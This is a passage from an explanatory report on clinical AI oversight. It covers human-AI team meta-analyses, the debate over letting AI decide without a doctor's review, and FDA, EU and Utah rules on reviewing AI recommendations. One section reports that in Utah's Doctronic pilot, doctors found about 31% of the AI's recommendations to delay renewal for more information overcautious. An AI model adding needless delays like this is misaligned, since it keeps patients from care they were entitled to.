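- the safety measures and human factors they studied, such as how easily clinicians could use the tool

For a care-plan tool, the most useful things to measure would be how often clinicians changed a draft, how long that took, how many extra tests followed and which serious errors clinicians missed. Researchers could plant errors in the drafts, as in the second Pakistani trial, to measure how many clinicians catch, provided that someone removes any they miss before the plan reaches a patient. DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, so a study can report all 27 items and still describe an unsafe tool.

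The next stage is a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two further guidelines for such trials, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for reporting the results. The Kenyan trial mostly covered mild illnesses. Patients with several long-term conditions would suit a trial of care plans better, because they go into hospital more often and a care plan has more time to affect their health.

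The supplier may have replaced the model by the time a trial ends. Even a small update can change which warnings a tool leaves out, so the hospital should repeat the retrospective test and a short period of silent running before it switches to the new version. Detecting a rise in severe errors from 3% to 6% takes about 745 cases for each version, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial, so a hundred would be too few. Fewer than 745 may be enough if both versions write plans for the same patients. The hospital should also keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

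## The proposal to let AI decide without a doctor's review

Hospitals that test AI recommendations usually assume that a clinician will make the final decision. In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who think that in some kinds of care the clinician will soon make the result worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they make four claims:

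- LLMs already match or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing out the relevant information, making a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
- Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
- Doctors' review is unlikely to catch up, because algorithm aversion makes them reject good advice and deskilling erodes their own ability.
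- AI that works without a doctor will therefore probably give better care in some workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Both Khoslas could profit from autonomous care, but readers can check their argument against published studies.

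### The evidence on the five tasks

The figures below are among those the authors cite, according to Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Task | AI | Doctors | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history (rated favourably) | 85% | 50% | 159 simulated visits |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first | 60% | 15.9% | Complex cases |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% | 159 simulated visits |
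| Finding the best insulin dose (median time) | 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |

The simulated visits come from the first AMIE study. The diagnosis figures compare OpenAI's o3 on 377 cases with 20 internists on 302 of them. The evidence on choosing tests is an early result for Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors at 19.1% lower cost. Those doctors worked without reference materials. In the later *Science* study, doctors could use them, and MAI-DxO was right 2.3 times as often.

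The insulin trial is the only one of these that measured a result in real patients. Finding the right dose takes repeated small adjustments, and a voice assistant can probably make them more often than a doctor who waits for the next appointment. The result may therefore come more from frequent contact than from better judgement. Patients would still benefit, but we couldn't infer from the result how AI handles a patient like the breathless woman, whose treatments can conflict.

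Evidence from real care is generally scarce. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to help review 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 of the studies used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

The essay acknowledges this, and also that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features. It exempts radiology from its argument because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. It also argues that many studies make AI look worse than it is because the researchers used older models or didn't give them instructions suited to the task. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models do generally score higher, so AI's lead on written cases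 is probably real and growing, but its lead in a clinic is still a prediction.

### Whether doctors make a better AI worse

The claim about teams rests mainly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. At least 20 were in medicine, and others tested students or people recruited online.

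To compare results across different scoring systems, the researchers used an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points around their average, a *g* of −0.5 means one average is 5 points lower than the other.

| People with AI, compared with | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
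| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI alone, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI clearly helped people, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies with that result. But when AI performed better than people did, adding a person moderately lowered its performance, as the essay claims.

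In two experiments that show this pattern, people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When they identified birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A simpler reason also follows from the condition worked out for the GPT-4 trials. People who are more accurate on their own have more chances to catch the AI's mistakes and fewer chances to reject its good corrections.

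The loss isn't inevitable, even when the AI is more accurate than the people. Suppose that in 100 reviews, both are right on 45, only the AI is right on 28, and only the people are right on 10. The people are then right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, the same rates as before. If the people accepted the AI's answer in 21 of the 28 reviews where only it was right, and kept their own in 8 of the 10 where only they were right, they would be right on 74, one more than the AI alone.

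The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner alone in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). They did slightly better than the better partner in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image (0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

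Choosing between two diagnoses is a decision task. Writing a care plan looks more like creation, but it also involves many decisions, such as whether to stop a drug, so doctors may not add more to care plans than to diagnoses. In the NOHARM study, doctors who wrote open-ended plans with GPT-5.4 scored below the leading models alone.

The essay also relies on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This is weaker support than it seems, because failing to outperform AI doesn't mean the teams did worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

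### Meta-analyses of doctors using LLMs

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested older kinds of AI, since GPT-4 came out only three months before the literature search ended. Later meta-analyses cover LLMs, but they mainly measure whether AI helps doctors, while the essay's argument depends on whether a doctor's involvement improves the AI's results.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies covering 498 doctors. Doctors with an LLM diagnosed slightly more accurately than those without one (*g* = 0.20, interval 0.12 to 0.29).

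Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies but could combine only two or three for any one measure. On scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with an LLM gained 4.9 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital could predict almost nothing from it. The result for accuracy alone was too uncertain to be useful. LLMs improved the quality of documentation but didn't save time overall, and about 26% to 36% of documents or statements still had factual errors.

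In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians using an LLM did not always do better than the AI. This finding is consistent with the essay, but it is too vague to confirm that adding a clinician does harm.

### Why the average doesn't settle how a better team would do

The average of −0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis describes few of the teams, because some did much worse than the better partner working alone and others did better. About 98% of the variation in these results was beyond what chance would produce.

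In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI also only gave advice and a person made the final decision. The average is therefore much stronger evidence about that arrangement than about others. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their teams did slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to look for better ways to combine people and AI, and don't conclude that combining them is a bad idea.

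The gap between AI and the doctors who use it isn't fixed, and the essay's main clinical example shows how much the design can matter. In that example, the first GPT-4 diagnosis trial, the model alone scored far higher than the doctors who used it. About a year later, doctors using Everett and colleagues' software came close to the AI's own score on the same six cases, although the software may not account for all of the improvement.

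A team can gain most when its members make different mistakes, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) calls diagnostic complementarity. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a comparison in which the clinicians, o1-preview or both were right 94.3% of the time. This "union accuracy" was 10% above the clinicians' accuracy alone. A real team would reach it only if someone always knew which answer to believe, but it shows how much a better design could gain.

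The essay treats old evidence inconsistently. It dismisses the 83-study meta-analysis for testing outdated models, but its claim about teams relies on experiments that mostly tested even older AI. A possible defence is that people's habits change more slowly than models do. That may be true of impatience or pride, but people's behaviour also depends on what the AI gives them. A doctor can ask an LLM why it rejected a diagnosis of heart failure, which wasn't possible with most older systems. On the other hand, a better way for doctors and AI to work together has to compete with the AI available at the time, working alone, and models are improving quickly.

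### Whether doctors will keep getting in the way

Emanuel expects the problem to grow as AI improves. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), he says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. For example, such an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. A doctor who wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers adds about ten errors and can remove only one.

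But none of the essay's examples comes close to 99.9% accuracy on an open-ended task. An AI that ranks the right diagnosis first in 60% of complex cases makes 400 mistakes in every 1,000 such cases. How many of these a doctor can catch depends on what the doctor knows that the AI doesn't.

Reportedly, about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The Kenyan officers who ignored good alerts may be an example. The Polish colonoscopy study cited in the essay is weak evidence of deskilling. Neither effect has to last. Doctors may accept good corrections more readily when they come with cited sources, and hospitals can arrange for doctors to practice without AI.

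The paper also compares medicine with chess. People and computers playing together were once stronger than computers alone, but by 2017 computers had overtaken even the best such teams. Chess players can see the whole board, however, while a patient's record can lack facts as important as the breathless woman's ibuprofen. Doctors can ask patients about such facts, but an AI that interviews patients might learn to do the same, so this advantage may also shrink.

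### The case for keeping the doctor

The physician Vinay Prasad accepts that AI alone may come to make better decisions than doctors using AI, and points out that it already solves mathematical problems no human has solved. But mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it, whereas doctors may find out whether a treatment plan was right only from what happens to the patient.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* objects to how the essay measures good care. Researchers have long divided the quality of care into structure (such as staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to patients). Most studies in the essay measure processes, such as taking a history or following a guideline. Ranji says decades of attempts to improve hospitals have shown that better process scores don't necessarily mean better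 care. Some processes have little effect on health, while trust and unintended harm are hard to score.

His example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the notes but not the rate of treatment failure. The warning is fair, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Emanuel could cite the same trial as evidence that people hinder AI, since the officers often ignored good advice.

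In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society. It describes three lasting responsibilities of doctors: human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Under the framework, doctors weigh competing risks against each patient's preferences and goals. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine, and doubts that anyone with chest pain wants an LLM to treat them in an emergency room.

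Whyte's question about chest pain relies on what people want today, which could change if AI proved safer. His distinction between a task and medical practice is harder to dismiss. Software might choose the best dose of the breathless woman's fluid tablets without detecting that she skips them on days she takes the bus. That is a reason to have somebody talk to her, but it doesn't follow that a doctor should check every dose the software chooses.

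In his book *A Giant Leap*, the physician Robert Wachter expects AI-aided doctors to provide the highest tier of care and AI on its own to be medicine's "economy class", according to the essay. His prediction depends on doctors adding knowledge that AI lacks, which is the point in dispute. If they mostly overrule good advice, patients who can see a doctor will pay more for worse care. Even if Wachter is right, AI alone could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise wait months or see nobody.

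### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have proposed a compromise in which AI and doctors divide cases between them instead of both working on every one. Topol has also criticized the essay, saying the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. His criticism is compatible with the proposal, since a clinic can hand over only the cases where it has good evidence that AI performs well.

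An invented example shows how dividing cases between AI and a doctor could improve accuracy. Of 1,000 cases, 800 are routine and 200 are complicated. AI is right in 95% of the routine cases and 70% of the complicated ones, while the doctor is right in 90% of the routine cases and 80% of the complicated ones. If AI handled the routine cases and the doctor handled the complicated ones, they would get 920 cases right, compared with 900 for AI alone and 880 for the doctor alone.

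| Arrangement | Right out of 1,000 | Cases the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 900 | 0 |
| Doctor decides every case | 880 | 1,000 |
| AI decides routine cases, doctor complicated ones | 920 | 200 |
| The same, but a fifth of each kind goes to the wrong one | 908 | 320 |

In this example, dividing the cases beats AI alone as long as fewer than a third are misdirected, and it saves most of the doctor's time. But the example assumes that misdirected cases are no harder than the rest. In practice, the dangerous ones may be complicated cases that look routine, such as heart failure in a woman whose COPD seems to explain all her symptoms. AI's confidence may not identify these cases, since AMIE's confidence didn't predict when it was right.

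Chest X-rays may be easier to divide between AI and doctors. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI teammates instead of AI doctors, credits a European-certified program called ChestLink with 99.9% sensitivity in chest X-ray screening. At that rate, it would miss one in every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. A clinic would also need to know how many normal X-rays the program clears, because a program could avoid missing any abnormal ones by flagging every image, which would save no work. The Swedish breast screening trial divided the work more cautiously, with one or two radiologists reading each mammogram depending on its risk score.

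A clinic can also divide the work on a single case between software and a doctor. Software could check the breathless woman's doses against her kidney function while the doctor examines her and agrees on goals with her. People still have to deliver babies and perform surgery, because today's robots can't do either on their own.

Trainees learn from routine cases and would lose that training if AI handled those cases instead. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack shuts down the computers. Those doctors would need practice, so a hospital would have to keep some routine cases for them even if AI handled such cases better.

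An AI system that works without a doctor may combine several AI agents. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. A clinic without doctors would need to test its whole system, even if each part scored well.

### Trials that could decide between these positions

Ranji wants comparisons in real care that measure patients' health, their experience, safety and unintended harm. Emanuel also wants more real-world studies, and blames the lack of them on liability, regulatory and payment rules that assume a doctor is in charge.

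The most direct test would randomly assign similar patients to a doctor with AI, AI alone, or a system that divides cases between the two. All three groups would use the same current model, and the doctors would have training and enough time, so that the trial didn't compare AI with a badly designed review. A fourth group could see doctors who don't use AI, although such doctors may be hard to find in the US, where 81% of surveyed doctors told the AMA in March 2026 that they used AI at work.

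If patients did at least as well with AI alone and suffered serious harm no more often, the result would support the essay's proposal for that kind of care. If patients were healthier when doctors used AI, it would support Wachter's view. Dividing the work between doctors and AI would be the best choice if it kept patients as safe as the safest group and took less of the doctors' time. Ranji's warning would apply if AI alone followed guidelines more closely but patients were no healthier.

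Such a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to detect a rise in serious harm from 1% to 1.5%, according to the formula used for the Kenyan trial. It should start with narrow, low-risk work, such as the repeat prescriptions in Utah's pilot, and give patients a quick way to reach a doctor.

Hospitals could test sooner whether a doctor's review removes more harm than it adds. Among low-risk drafts that have already passed silent testing, software could randomly choose which ones a doctor reviews before the patient receives them. Independent experts would then check both groups for serious errors without knowing which drafts a doctor had seen. The essay's conclusion about review rests mostly on experiments outside medicine.

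Trials can't show how safe AI has to be before people accept it. Emanuel thinks the public forgives a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. A health service might therefore keep doctors in charge even if AI alone caused somewhat fewer deaths, but it should then tell patients that more people die as a result.

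## What the law requires of the doctor who reviews AI output

Most health systems legally require a doctor to be in charge, but the doctor's duties vary. US law exempts some software from regulation because a clinician can check its reasoning. The EU's AI Act requires makers and hospitals to equip the people who oversee high-risk AI. Utah lets one company's AI renew prescriptions under supervision that loosens if the AI performs well. None of the three specifies how a doctor should review a recommendation, so courts may have to decide afterwards whether the review was good enough.

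### The American test for exempt software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) describes how the software industry pressed Congress to clarify which programs this covered. Congress responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which takes five categories of software out of the definition of a device. One category is decision support that meets all of these criteria:

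- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the last one, it recommends that makers state who the software is for, which data it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance also warns that urgency makes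 automation bias worse.

The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 guidance, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions the statute didn't contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA didn't ask for public comment before issuing the new version, which is unusual for changes of this size.

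The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The 2022 guidance excluded such software from the exemption, which gave makers a reason to list several options even when only one made sense. The FDA still considers this software a device, but no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic or estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is still regulated.

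A list at least reminds the doctor that there are alternatives. With a single answer, the doctor has to think of them unaided.

### A ranked list of diagnoses and a sepsis score

Suppose an LLM gives the breathless woman's doctor a ranked list of diagnoses with links to its sources. In another hospital, a program calculates a score for each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm without showing what raised the score.

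| Criterion | Ranked list with sources | Opaque sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met if it reads the radiologist's report, not the X-ray itself | Not met if it analyses continuous monitoring |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met if it uses only separate test results |
| Supports a professional's judgement | Met | Not met, because it gives a specific alarm |
| Basis open to review | Met if the doctor can see the inputs, sources and test results | Not met, because it is urgent and unexplained |
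| Outcome | Probably exempt | Regulated as a device |

Links alone wouldn't exempt the list. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies remains a device because doctors can't read the full studies or see which ones best match their patient. The maker of a general-purpose LLM might also struggle to explain how it had tested the model on patients like this woman.

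The list could lose its exemption if its maker intended it for emergencies. The new leniency wouldn't cover an answer of only "heart failure", because pneumonia and a clot in the lung are still plausible.

The FDA would regulate the sepsis alarm even if every alert came with a complete explanation, because the decision is urgent. Regulation puts duties on the maker, but the doctor who hears the alarm may still not know what triggered it.

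The exemption depends on what the maker intends doctors to be able to do. Nobody has to measure whether doctors catch the software's mistakes, although the FDA says some makers may need to test usability. The dermatology study of CORA showed that doctors can accept a wrong answer even with the sources in front of them. The FDA doesn't check exempt software as a device before it reaches doctors, so the doctors' review may be the main safeguard.

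### What the EU asks of makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This category includes most software that helps doctors diagnose or choose treatment.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The maker has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

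- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The maker can build safeguards into the product or specify ones for the hospital to put in place.

Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A doctor who uses AI in their own practice is the deployer and has these duties personally. An employed doctor generally doesn't, but must still meet professional standards.

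Under Article 14, the maker of the software whose care plan wrongly continued the woman's apixaban should let the doctor see that the sources disagree. Under Article 26, the hospital should choose a reviewer who knows that the software can miss scanned letters and has the authority to reject its draft. A hospital that allows 90 seconds per plan has arguably failed to support the reviewer, but the Act sets no minimum time.

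Article 14 doesn't mention algorithm aversion. A course that warned staff only about over-reliance would fit the article's wording, but it might lead them to reject more good advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since trained doctors in Pakistan scored lower when their AI's advice contained planted errors.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses. That list includes triage of emergency patients.

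Systems already on sale by then are generally exempt from the duties unless their makers significantly change the design. Prof. Valmed, which has had its CE mark since 2025, could therefore be exempt. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that Articles 14 and 26 should no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital that wants effective oversight before 2028 can adopt the two articles as its own policy, since neither requires new technology.

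### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot tests how a state might relax a doctor's review in stages. A 2024 state law lets officials suspend some rules while a company tests AI. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

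Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 drugs, charges $4 per renewal, and excludes injectables, ADHD medicines and pain management drugs. However, the list in the agreement includes the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen. It also includes familiar long-term treatments, such as metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Some drugs on the list carry more risk, including the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

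Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The software searches Surescripts, a national database, for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It must pass the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication or a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case is too complex for its rules. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

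This could fail for the breathless woman. Apixaban, ibuprofen and furosemide, a common fluid tablet, are all on the list. She could photograph her old apixaban bottle, and Surescripts might show no newer prescription because the hospital stopped the drug without replacing it. The software would then depend on her to mention the bleeding ulcer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record.

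The agreement sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients, although Becker's Hospital Review describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean far more checking. Across 190 drugs, 250 patients would average about 1.3 per drug. In practice, common drugs would account for most renewals, so phase one could end before a doctor had checked any renewals of some riskier drugs. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%.

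In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. It also says Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two, so reaching 250 patients isn't enough. The agreement lists ways to measure safety, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor, though the state says medical professionals reviewed the pilot before it began.

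Doctronic's original agreement was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated prescription renewals soon, but Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve each one. That month, the state also announced three new clinical pilots, including one in which August AI will renew prescriptions. Doctors will again check the first renewals in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot sorts its drugs by risk, starts with the safer ones and has outside evaluators. These measures address some of the weaknesses in the Doctronic agreement.

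Origo also gives early results for Doctronic. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases, it recommended getting more information first, such as a blood test, and doctors thought 31% of these recommendations were overcautious. Out of 1,000 renewal requests, doctors would question about 65 renewals and consider about 87 delays unnecessary.

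A disagreement between the doctor and the AI isn't necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Agreement doesn't prove that the AI is safe, because automation bias could raise the agreement rate if doctors see the AI's recommendation before deciding. That could also move the pilot closer to phase two. Having some doctors decide without seeing the recommendation would show how much of the agreement was independent.

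It is also unsettled whether Doctronic needs federal permission. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients is a medical device, but Doctronic's executives say their AI practises medicine, which states regulate. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Whether the rules secure a real review

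The first four rows below list what a reviewer needs, according to van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. The last row adds a check on whether the review works.

| | FDA exemption | EU AI Act | Utah, phase one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Maker explains it | Maker explains it, hospital provides trained staff | Company trains its doctors |
| Time to assess | Excludes urgent uses, sets no minimum | Requires support, sets no minimum | Sets no minimum |
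| Authority to reject | Assumed | Required | Doctor must approve |
| Way to intervene | Assumed | Required | Doctor can block the renewal |
| Measure of errors caught | None | None set | Rate of agreement with the AI |

The EU's rules come closest to securing effective review, because they make the maker responsible for the product and the hospital responsible for the reviewer's working conditions. But they do little to ensure that reviewers have enough time, and a hospital could mistake a training certificate for competence. The FDA's test ensures that doctors get information they could use to review the output, but not that they review it. Utah guarantees that a doctor approves every renewal in phase one. It is also the only one of the three that collects figures on the result, though these can't distinguish approvals given after careful review from those given with a quick click.

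In phase three, Utah would keep a doctor's name on renewals the doctor may never have seen. That might be acceptable for a safe drug if the AI had proved reliable, but patients would then be relying on the AI's record for their safety. Reviewing a monthly sample can reveal a common fault, but it would miss at least 90% of rare dangerous renewals.

### Blame for following AI and for overriding it

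A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused harm. If AI was involved, its output may be in the record, and the patient's lawyer can compare it with what the doctor did.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied how this might affect jurors. They asked 1,334 US adults whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer had met the duty of care. Participants first read different accounts of what the AI had found. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

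| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist didn't | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, and half of the AI's alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists were blamed more for overriding a correct AI in both the brain bleed and lung cancer cases, but agreeing with a wrong AI did not clearly reduce blame compared with not using AI. Information about the AI's false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

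The study's participants each read a short account on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Many claims also never reach a jury. Every radiologist in the study had missed a disease, so the results don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy.

A doctor can be blamed for following a wrong AI recommendation, because the patient can argue that the doctor should have checked it. The doctor can also be blamed for overriding a right one, because the patient can point to it as a warning that the doctor ignored. When a doctor correctly overrides a recommendation, the patient usually comes to no harm, so the case doesn't reach court.

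This could push doctors towards accepting every alert. Suppose AI marks 100 scans as suspicious and half of the alerts are false. A careful radiologist dismisses 40 of the false alarms but also two real cancers. Accepting every alert would avoid those two missed cancers and any lawsuits over them, but send 40 more healthy people for further tests. Whether that is worthwhile should depend on how dangerous the cancers and the tests are, but fear of being sued gives the radiologist a reason to accept every alert regardless.

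Doctors can partly protect themselves by recording why they disagreed with the AI, for example "marked area is an old scar, unchanged since 2021". Hospitals can help by measuring how often the AI raises false alarms among their own patients, so that a court doesn't judge an override as if the AI were always right. Neither step guarantees that a doctor will win a case.

Under Utah's agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. Patients who are harmed can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance for its AI. This division of blame is reasonable if the doctor had no real chance to review the renewal. A hospital doctor who has to approve 40 drafts an hour has little more chance to review them, but doesn't get the same protection.
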